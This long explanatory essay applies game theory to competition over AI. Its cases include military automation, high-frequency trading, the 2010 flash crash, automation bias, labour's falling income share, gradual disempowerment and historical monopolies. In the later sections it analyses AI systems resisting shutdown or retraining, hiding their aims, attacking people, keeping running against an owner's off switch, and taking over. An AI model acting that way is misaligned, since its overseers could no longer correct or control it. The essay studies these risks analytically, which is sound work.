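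Horowitz expects states to take fewer such risks the more confident they are that their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. This may be partly because secure weapons reduce the harm of being slower. In the speed game, if they cut the slower side's loss from 5 to 3, a side that keeps human review against an automated rival ends at −7, better than the −8 it would get by automating too. Automating alone still yields 1, so the game becomes chicken, and one side may automate without the other following.

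Armed forces may also not automate so readily. Horowitz points out that they want their weapons to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control of escalation. Difficulty in validating AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Nuclear powers have long planned for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so a faster defeat need not undermine deterrence. For these reasons, commanders may put the loss from their own accidents well above 4.

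Leaders could also underestimate the losses from accidents. Horowitz describes early "hype periods" in which people think a technology works better than it does. Suppose losses from accidents total 12, but leaders believe they total 8. A side that automates alone expects to gain 1 but loses 1. If both sides make this mistake, each ends at −12. The opposite error can come later, when a system has improved but its users still distrust it.

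### The race for speed on stock exchanges

Trading is the best-documented case because exchanges record orders to the millionth of a second. In the early 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions. Today markets are almost entirely electronic, and trading has become cheaper, according to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). The paper measures one harmful part of the change, the race to exploit out-of-date prices.

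Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share for 100 pence when public news raises its value to 101. The firm tries to cancel the offer while five equally fast rivals try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm's cancellation arrives first only about one time in six. Otherwise, a rival gains a penny, even though everyone saw the news at the same moment. Firms protect themselves by charging more for ordinary trades, and they all have reason to pay for slightly faster connections.

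Standard market data leave out failed orders, so researchers could see the winning trades but not who lost these races, or even that a race had taken place. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the full message traffic for the London Stock Exchange's 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015. The top 100 shares averaged 537 races a day each, and these races accounted for about 22% of their trading volume. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but the researchers estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

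A blink lasts at least ten thousand times as long as the winning margin in these races. A firm that required a person to approve each order would lose every race, so people choose the strategy and leave individual decisions to machines. As in the speed game, the races also transfer money from slower traders to faster ones. Six firms won 82% of the races, often at the expense of traders outside that group.

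Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval and then execute them together in an auction. If the interval lasts a tenth of a second, a lead of ten millionths of a second matters only when news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of the interval. The firm in the example would almost always have time to cancel its offer, and rivals who wanted the share would have to outbid one another. Budish and colleagues also argue that trading in batches would give firms less reason to sacrifice reliable code for speed. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading, measured as the gap between the price they pay and the market price, by 17%.

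Trading in batches reduces the gain from speed for every firm at once. No firm could achieve this alone, because it would lose money if it waited while others did not. An exchange can impose the rule on all its customers, but no similar authority can impose one on armed forces.

### The crash of May 2010

The accident half of the game also has a counterpart in trading. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that phrase from the official findings of the two American market regulators.

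The program sold more as trading volume rose, according to CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010). If 50,000 contracts traded in one minute, the rule would call for selling 4,500 in the next. At 100,000, it would call for selling 9,000, even if the extra volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By then, buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly reducing the value of shares by about $1 trillion. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which their price stabilised and began to recover. Some shares kept falling, and within 20 minutes more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier levels. By 3:08 p.m., 36 minutes after the sale began, most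 prices were back to normal.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders' buying and selling followed price movements in the same way on the day of the crash as on the three previous days. But these traders and the other intermediaries never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The crash therefore shows how much damage a crude instruction can do when other machines respond to it within seconds, but not that speed alone is dangerous.

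A machine also stopped the fall, by pausing trading under rules that people had set in advance. Similar rules could keep some human control over weapons, for example by making automated forces stop firing after an unexpected exchange of fire. But the pause in Chicago applied to everyone trading the contract, whereas an army that stops firing alone lets its enemy attack unopposed.

### Who decides when a person signs

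An organisation that still requires human approval may nonetheless lose control of its decisions. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. Subordinates gain more of this authority when, among other things, their superior is overloaded or a decision is urgent.

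Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to check a proposed target properly, and targeting software proposes 80 an hour. The officer can check six and must decide on the other 74 largely on trust. If the software speeds up to 160 an hour, the officer's real authority falls from 7.5% of the proposals to under 4%, even though a person must still approve every strike. The commander may even welcome the arrangement. Aghion and Tirole find that giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control.

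*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to language models that advise managers. A model that proposes the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority even if a manager signs off on the decision. The company that built the model also has some of that authority, because training limits which recommendations the model will make. Park compared Meta's Llama before and after such training, using business scenarios with two options. The trained version was much less likely to reverse its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to.

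Suppose a model favours one option 90% of the time under neutral instructions, and a customer wants the other. In Park's mathematics, the customer needs the model to move a certain distance from its usual behaviour, and that distance is about three times as great if the model favours the first option 99% of the time. Customers can reword their instructions, but they can't increase the distance that the developer's training allows. Some of this rigidity is useful because it makes a model harder to talk into giving harmful advice. The experiments cover management decisions, so they don't show how a military model would behave.

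### Automation bias and the false alarm of 1983

Automation bias can also lead people to hand over real authority without noticing. Horowitz's evidence for this bias includes *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Volunteers with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those without one. They missed events the aid failed to report, and some followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

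Training can reduce the problem. In a small experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues in 2008, operators who had seen the automation fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. Officers who know that a mistake could kill someone may be more careful than laboratory volunteers, but they may also be tired, have less time, and be using a system that has been right for months.

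The best-known case of a person resisting such a system occurred in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Petrov later explained that a real attack would have involved far more missiles than the few on his screen.

Even a good system's alarm deserves doubt when attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is one in 100,000, and the system detects 99% of real attacks but gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1%. An officer who knows only that the system detects 99% of attacks could easily conclude that an attack is almost certain.

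Horowitz notes that an AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because no large record of real ones exists. If its owners trusted it completely, they might remove the watch officers. Even if the officers stayed, one in Petrov's position might believe a false alarm. AI could also help by recognising a launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to think, provided they used it to check the warning and not to fire earlier.

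### Does AI make human judgment more valuable?

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whose bargaining analysis appeared earlier, argue that AI makes people more important in war. They say current AI makes prediction easier, such as whether a vehicle in a photograph is a tank, but someone must still judge what the prediction is for, which mistakes are tolerable and whether to shoot. As prediction gets easier, good data and good judgment become more valuable, much as cheap cameras increase the demand for people who can tell which pictures matter. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect friction and controversy rather than rapid robotic wars.

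Their argument is persuasive for decisions that are rare and poorly defined, such as whether to start a war. It is weaker for repeated choices with a clear goal, such as intercepting incoming missiles. AI has also changed since 2022. Models now draft plans and recommend actions, so they offer a kind of judgment as well as prediction, though people can reasonably prefer human judgment.

A more basic difficulty is that armed forces may not keep human judgment even when it is valuable. In the speed game, one side's human review prevents 8 points of losses from accidents, but that side receives only 4 points of the benefit and gives up 5 in speed. Dropping the review can therefore be rational for that side, even though it removes a protection both sides need.

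### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the school site as a target.

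AI's part in the decision remains uncertain. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published the results by late October. Officials involved in an internal review told Bloomberg that the causes were flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises their account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though the title mentions only AI. People working slowly from the same old images might also have chosen the school.

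David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If so, a person had formal authority over the strike, but whether that person had real authority depends on what the software showed, how recent the images were and how much time there was to question them. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned more generally that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

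US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, has since tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the second system makes different mistakes from the first. For example, if one proposed target in 100 is wrong and the check independently misses a tenth of the errors, one proposed target in 1,000 will be wrong and still get through. But if both systems rely on the same outdated photograph, the check may miss all the resulting errors.

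### Who sets the limits

The Pentagon plans to expand its use of autonomous weapons. In December 2026, the news site DefenseScoop reported on an internal memo about a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would combine the department's drone efforts and start work by October 2027. Plans for a new command don't show how much its weapons will decide without people.

The AI company Anthropic also tried to set limits, asking the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability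 to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government's worry resembles Park's point that a developer retains some real authority over its customers' decisions. An elected government has reason to object if a supplier can change how its weapons or analysts behave. But Anthropic asked for a limit on machines acting without people, and its defeat does not give officers more time to check a target.

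The speed game suggests what each side has at stake in a dispute of this kind. A country that keeps human review while its rival automates ends at −9, 1 point worse than if it automates too, which supports the government's case. But its restraint also halves the two countries' combined loss, from 16 to 8. A limit that bound both countries would remove the loss, but a company cannot negotiate one with a foreign army.

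States have tried for over a decade to negotiate an agreement on autonomous weapons. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to develop rules for these weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The agreement doesn't settle whether they will be binding. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

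Some observers want a new process outside the convention, where a willing majority could agree on a treaty without the objectors. That might establish a standard, but in the speed game a limit helps little if the countries with the fastest weapons stay out. Even the countries that joined would struggle to verify one another's compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval during an inspection may act alone after a software update.

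Horowitz suggests a more modest agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about their deployed systems, making accidents less likely to escalate. In the speed game, this would reduce the harm from accidents, which leaves both sides better off if they both automate but also makes automating more attractive. If the harm fell from 8 to 4, two automated sides would end at −4 each instead of −8, but each would gain 3 rather than 1 by choosing to automate.

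## When people compete with the automated systems themselves

Most of the games discussed so far have people on both sides, with machines as their weapons or agents. Other models put people on one side and machines on the other. The machines may take over people's work, make firms and governments less dependent on people, or pursue goals that conflict with human goals.

### Tasks for machines and tasks for people

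*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) treats production as a set of tasks. Machines take over existing tasks, while firms invent new ones that people at first do better. For example, software took over much of bookkeeping, but firms then needed people to design software.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, and buyers spend the same amount on each. People do 60 of them, so the labour share (the share of income that goes to workers) is 60%. Each new task replaces an old one that machines already do, which keeps the total at 100. If output grows by 3% a year in every case, ten years bring these results:

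| Tasks machines take over each year | New tasks people get each year | Labour share after ten years | Change in workers' total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 60% | +34% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | +12% |
| 3 | 0, because machines take the new tasks too | 30% | −33% |

If machines take over three tasks a year and people gain two new ones, workers' share of output falls by a sixth over ten years, but their total pay still rises because the economy has grown by a third. If machines also take the new tasks, output would have to double in ten years to keep total pay level, and people would run out of tasks after 20 years.

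The economy has some tendency to correct itself. In a summary of their work, Acemoglu and Restrepo explain that automation usually raises productivity more than wages, which makes labour relatively cheap. Firms then profit more from inventing new tasks for people. But they add that nothing guarantees this effect is strong enough for new tasks to keep pace with automation.

The correction depends on what machines cost. If a new service needs an hour of work and a firm can pay a person $30 or rent a machine for $45, it hires the person. If the machine's price falls to $5, the firm will hire a person only for less than $5, which is too little to live on in a rich country. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's full model, machines eventually do every task if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. Otherwise, the economy can settle into a stable path where automation and new tasks advance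 together.

In their model, people start with an advantage in new tasks. That assumption was reasonable in 2018, when a machine usually needed years of engineering for each job. An AI system that can learn a new job from a written description might be doing it before firms have trained anyone.

### Workers' share of American income

American workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). By a different measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of the whole economy's income that quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits reached a record share,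 according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

The figures don't show that AI caused the decline in labor's share of income, although it looks like what would happen if machines gained tasks faster than people did. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so much of the fall came before today's language models. Competition from imports, weaker unions and large firms' power over prices could all have contributed. To test the task model, economists would need to count the tasks machines took over and the new ones people gained, which income statistics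 don't record.

Workers' pay can also rise while their share of income falls. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation while output per hour rose by 2.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### When checking the work becomes the bottleneck

People could take on the new task of checking what machines produce. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that such checking will become the main limit on growth. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making automation cheaper, but checking still takes human time and experience. The danger lies in work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

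Firms may have good reason to enter it. Suppose an AI agent drafts contracts for $1 each, and a sound contract is worth $50. One in 20 contracts has a hidden flaw that makes it worthless and does $2,000 of harm. The firm pays $100 of that, and other people pay the rest. A lawyer who would catch every flaw costs $60 per contract.

| | Firm's average profit per contract | Average gain or loss to everyone |
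|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | $41.50 | −$53.50 |
| A lawyer checks for $60 | −$13.50 | −$13.50 |
| A lawyer with better tools checks for $20 | $26.50 | $26.50 |

The firm sends out unchecked contracts. Better checking tools alone would not change this, since the firm would still earn $15 more per contract by not checking. If the law made it pay for all the harm, it would not use the agent while checking cost $60, but would use it and check its work once checking cost $20. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend both liability rules and public investment in ways to verify AI's work.

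They also expect fewer people to be able to check the systems' work. Junior lawyers learn to spot a bad contract by drafting hundreds of ordinary ones, so a firm that automates the drafting stops training its future checkers. Senior lawyers may speed up the decline by recording what they know, because the records become training data for the systems that replace them. An officer who approves targets faster than anyone could check them has already lost most of the real authority over those decisions, and an entire profession could lose its authority in the same way.

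The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that checking must stay slow. Computers can check mathematical proofs, and automated tests catch many software errors. But these methods work when someone has written down exactly what counts as correct. It is harder to write a test for whether a contract serves the client's interests or a school's new timetable is good for its pupils. Using a second AI to judge such questions helps less if it misses the same errors as the first, a danger Catalini and colleagues also stress.

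### Losing influence without a fight

Workers who lose income may also lose political influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to run them. If AI does that work instead, these institutions could gradually stop serving human interests, even if AI never rebels or suddenly becomes much more capable.

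People influence what firms make by spending their wages. A firm whose customers are mostly other automated firms has less reason to make what households want. Owners of shares and land would still have income without wages, but many people own little of either.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government raises 100 in taxes, of which 80 depend on citizens' work, and protesters demand a reform that would cost it 25. A strike that stopped half of all work would cost the government 40, so it grants the reform. Once machines do most of the work, only 20 of the 100 depend on citizens. The same strike would then cost 10, less than the reform, so the government can refuse. A government with automated police also doesn't need to worry whether officers will obey an order to clear the streets.

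Culture is harder to model. Songs, beliefs and customs have always been made and passed on by people, and were less likely to last if they badly harmed the people who held them. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise cultural material for one another, so its spread might depend less on whether people can live well by it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in the others. For instance, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby against redistribution, and AI-written news could persuade voters that this is fair.

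One objection is that owners and voters can still set the rules. People still own a company when machines run it, and they can vote to tax its profits. If the labour share fell to 20%, a 40% tax on all other income would raise 32% of national income to distribute. With wages, people would then receive 52%, about as much as American workers get now. Automation could therefore make people richer and give them more free time.

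But income from taxes is less secure than income from work. A worker can withdraw labour that an employer needs, while someone living on public payments depends on the government's willingness to continue them. Elections protect such people only as long as those in power respect the results, and the strike example suggests why they might have less reason to. Competition between states adds to the problem, because a country that taxes its AI industry heavily may fall behind one that reinvests everything. The loss of influence isn't inevitable, but voters would do better to secure their claims while governments still need them.

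*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment could lead to riots or the election of a government that promises to stop automation. Either might interrupt the process long before people had lost the power to do so.

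### Companies without people

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote a fictional account of how competition between firms could produce a similar result. Companies buy software that automates their management. The more automated a company is, the faster it closes deals, so its rivals must automate too or lose business. Eventually the most automated firms trade mainly with one another. Board members cannot follow what their companies are doing, but profits are rising. The firms gradually use up land, water and air that people need and machines do not. By the time people agree to stop these firms, they depend on them for their basic needs.

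This outcome doesn't depend on any single company. If the authorities closed the most ruthless firm, another would take over its customers. Critch therefore looks at the competition between firms as well as whether each AI system does what its owner wants.

AI that truly worked for its owners might still fail to protect the air they need. Suppose 100 firms each use a process that earns their owners 3 units but causes 10 units of environmental harm, spread equally over the owners of all the firms. Each firm's owners bear only 0.1 of the harm from their own process, so they gain 2.9 by continuing. When all 100 firms continue, each group of owners gains 3 and loses 10. Perfectly obedient AI would still carry on, because each group of owners does better by continuing whatever the others do.

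Governments already use pollution laws to deal with problems like this, and AI could help owners negotiate and enforce a common rule. Critch's scenario therefore also requires regulators to be too slow, too confused or too dependent on the firms to act. That is more plausible if the firms operate across many countries than if one government can fine them all.

### Why people and AI might attack each other

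AI systems with goals of their own might also come into open conflict with people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models this conflict as a game between "humans" and "AIs". The model is meant for systems of very roughly human ability, because people can reliably control much weaker systems, and much stronger ones might neither fear people nor need anything from them.

Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs are illustrative, with people's first in each cell:

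| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although each would have been three times better off if both had kept the peace.

Here, people "attack" an AI by shutting it down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI "attacks" by doing anything that could stop people from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that each side tries to disable the other permanently, because an opponent that recovered could strike back.

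The law helps make attack the default because companies own their AI systems and may delete them at will. A company would replace a system that shares 40% of its aims with one that shares 80%. A system capable of strategy would expect this and would have reason to resist if it had goals that shutdown would frustrate. Since police and governments would support the company, the system might also have reason to act against them. Replacing the system benefits the company but exposes everyone to the danger of retaliation.

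Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which language models hid their aims or resisted changes to them. Researchers set up these situations to see whether such behaviour was possible, so the tests don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. The payoffs are also open to dispute. If attacking an unprepared opponent were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, perhaps because the war destroyed more, neither side would want to attack first. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation could be a coordination game or a game of chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these to escape.

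Threatening to punish an AI would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has little more to lose. A legal right not to be switched off would not help much either, because people would have reason to withdraw it as AI became more powerful, and the AI could foresee this. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would also be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

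### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A court can enforce a bargain of that size. If each side gains 3 from every trade, after 1,667 trades it has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

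The two sides must be patient for this to work. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would in general just require more trades. But if each trade is worth only a fraction *d* of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than

3 / (1 − *d*)

This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, each side would have to value next year's trades at about 80% or more of this year's. With one trade a week, the figure is about 97%. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, which would make the condition much easier to meet. But an AI that expected its owner to replace it next month might still prefer to attack.

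Trade also does not remove the danger of mistrust. Contracts turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, people should choose it only if they think the AI is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%.

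People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant, Betty, $300 to do it in an hour, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty is slower than Alice at tax returns but has a comparative advantage in them, meaning she gives up less by doing them. People might likewise maintain an AI's computers while it did something it valued far more.

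Unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself, so when it does a tax return it gives up only the best other use of the computing power, which might be worth $500 or $5. Betty can't charge more than that. Comparative advantage can therefore keep trade going even if people earn too little to live on. Cheap machines create the same problem in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. If people's land and power stations became worth more to the AI than their future work, it would again have a motive to attack.

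### Would people and AI go to war?

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model to people and AI and finds several reasons they might fail to reach a settlement both prefer to fighting.

As in the earlier dispute over territory, talks could fail because the two sides disagree about who would win a war. They are likely to disagree because AI capabilities are hard to measure, such a war would have no precedent, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence very differently.

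A rapid rise in the AI's power could cause a war even if both sides agreed about the odds. In the earlier two-period game, the declining side attacked if its rival's chance of winning was about to more than double. If one upgrade would raise an AI's chance from 20% to 50%, people would do better to attack before the upgrade. A cap that kept the later chance at 40% or below would make peace possible, which is why Goldstein recommends limits on AI improvement. The race between developers would make those limits hard to adopt, since each would want its rivals to accept the cap first.

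People and AI systems could also find it hard to keep a war small. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities or stopped at a river because each expected the other to respect the same line. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory to spare in return. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike, perhaps by giving AI systems some territory, and also considers letting them take part in democratic politics. Territory would give an AI something to lose, but it would also give it a base. An AI that could vote and copy itself could soon outvote everyone else unless the law limited its copies.

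One criticism of this approach is that AI systems are not a nation and may have no way to act together. Goldstein replies that they could begin with something like a strike, then build organisations for mutual protection. Or they might fight a civil war within existing states, which would take less coordination. This shows that collective action is possible, but the argument still depends on many systems sharing an interest against people. Two copies of one model working for rival companies might share more interests with their owners than with each other.

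Another criticism is that an AI powerful enough to fight a war should also forecast well enough to avoid one. It could warn both sides that talks were about to fail. But people would have to believe the warning, and an AI that stood to gain from concessions would have reason to exaggerate the danger. Better forecasts would help most if people could check them independently.

Goldstein's model does not cover an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by fighting people. Such an AI might have no more reason to negotiate with people than people have to negotiate with the ants under a building site.

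### Matching what other AI systems do

People facing a hostile AI could have AI of their own. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has examined the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that whatever an AI with other goals does to gain influence over the future, people with equally capable AI on their side can do too. Under this assumption, if such people start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99%, however clever the other AI's strategy is.

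The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. The second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could copy it, and an extra mark on the board never hurts. In the same way, if buying data centres is the best route to power, people's AI can buy them too. People do not need to know yet how they want to use that power, as long as they can decide later.

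Christiano also lists ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that developers might not manage to build AI that is both capable and on people's side. People are also physically fragile. A hostile AI could release a disease that kills people but not machines, and people have no equivalent threat to make in return. People may also be easier to manipulate than an AI, so someone else's AI could change their minds even while their own AI protects their money.

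People may also care less than an AI about the distant future. Christiano expects them to lose a share of influence only once as a result, because those who do care could keep matching the AI's investments. The loss would be much greater if it recurred every year. Suppose the AI starts with 1% of all resources and reinvests all its income, so its resources grow by 10% a year, while people spend part of their income on living expenses and theirs grow by 7%. The AI would hold about 4% of all resources after 50 years and 72% after 200.

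People may also be able to copy an AI's strategy but find that it isn't worthwhile. Suppose people and an AI have equal chances of gaining control of the future peacefully, but either could try to seize it by a method that works 60% of the time and otherwise destroys both. Control is worth 100 to whichever side has it. If the AI wins, people survive in reduced circumstances, which they value at 70, while the AI gets nothing if people win. The AI prefers to try, because its expected payoff is then 60 instead of 50. People could try first, but they too would expect only 60. If they wait for the AI to try, they can expect 42. Their best choice is to surrender at once and keep the 70. Although their technology is just as good, they give up control because they have more to lose from a disaster.

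In noughts and crosses, one player's loss is always the other's gain, so there is no such trap. The proof does not apply to contests in which both sides can lose everything.

Another dispute is over how people would control an AI that competes on their behalf. If the AI defers to its owner even when the owner is mistaken, a rival without that restraint can exploit the mistakes. Christiano argues that the AI should do what its owner would want after careful thought, which includes keeping the owner informed and in control. The AI could then use strategies that the owner could not have invented. But it might also conclude that its owner, after careful thought, would not want to turn it off, and so keep running when the owner pressed the off switch.

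## What the historical comparisons show

Nobody has seen a war between people and AI or the end of a race to superintelligence, so writers on both subjects often argue from history. Five past contests provide dates and figures for quantities the models leave unspecified, especially how much a side gains by being first.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the bomb and look for lessons in this monopoly, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The magazine Dialogue Review argues that the United States could in theory have used its head start to become an unchallengeable world government, if necessary through a nuclear first strike.

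The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Each was about as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, a team of about 40 needed two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. The Soviet Union had recently kept fighting Germany despite losing about 27 million people in the war.

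The bomb also gave the United States little leverage short of war. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe during these years, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade for eleven months, but Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes that supplied the city, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb.

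Some people did call for using the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. In the version of Fearon's model of preventive attack without a last period, such views had some logic. Suppose the Soviet Union had a 40% chance of winning a war over Europe during the monopoly and would have a 60% chance afterwards, and the United States valued each year at nine tenths of the year before. Suppose also that its losses from the war would equal three times what it gains from holding the disputed territory for a year. The United States would then do better to attack early, which is worth 3 of those yearly gains, than to keep the peace, which is worth at most 1.9.

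The United States did not attack, so either its leaders expected a very costly war or they were not weighing the choice in this way. There is evidence for both. The Harmon committee expected the war to continue long after the bombing, and a 1950 review of American strategy rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. The government also thought it had more time. Its intelligence agencies considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

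In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the bombs first and set up controls later. Negotiations lasted until the Soviet test of 1949, after which there was no chance of a central authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the Baruch Plan for lessons about later technologies and trace five earlier proposals, starting with one by the physicist Niels Bohr in July 1944. Signore Galilei (2026), in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes*, compares the plan with today's choices about superintelligence.

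Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Suppose Stalin valued a world without bombs at 80, a Soviet bomb at 60, and opening the country to inspectors while the Americans kept their arsenal at 10. Accepting Baruch's plan would have made sense only if he thought the Americans were at least 71% likely to keep their promise to disarm. The Soviet Union also had a good alternative to a deal, because its own bomb was only three years away.

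An AI monopoly might be shorter than the nuclear one, because a thief can copy a model's weights, while a bomb needs uranium and huge factories. But if an AI system could speed up AI research, its owner might gain more from a four-year monopoly than the United States did, because a bomb does not help to design the next bomb.

### The race to build battleships

A new weapon can also wipe out its inventor's existing lead. In December 1906 Britain completed the battleship HMS Dreadnought. It had ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. Britain had roughly twice as many older battleships as Germany, but the new ship made both countries' older ships second-rate, leaving Britain with a lead of only one ship of the new type.

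Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that the money and reorganisation a military innovation requires determine how quickly it spreads, and so how long the first state to use it keeps an advantage. Battle fleets are among the book's cases, and Horowitz has since applied the argument to AI.

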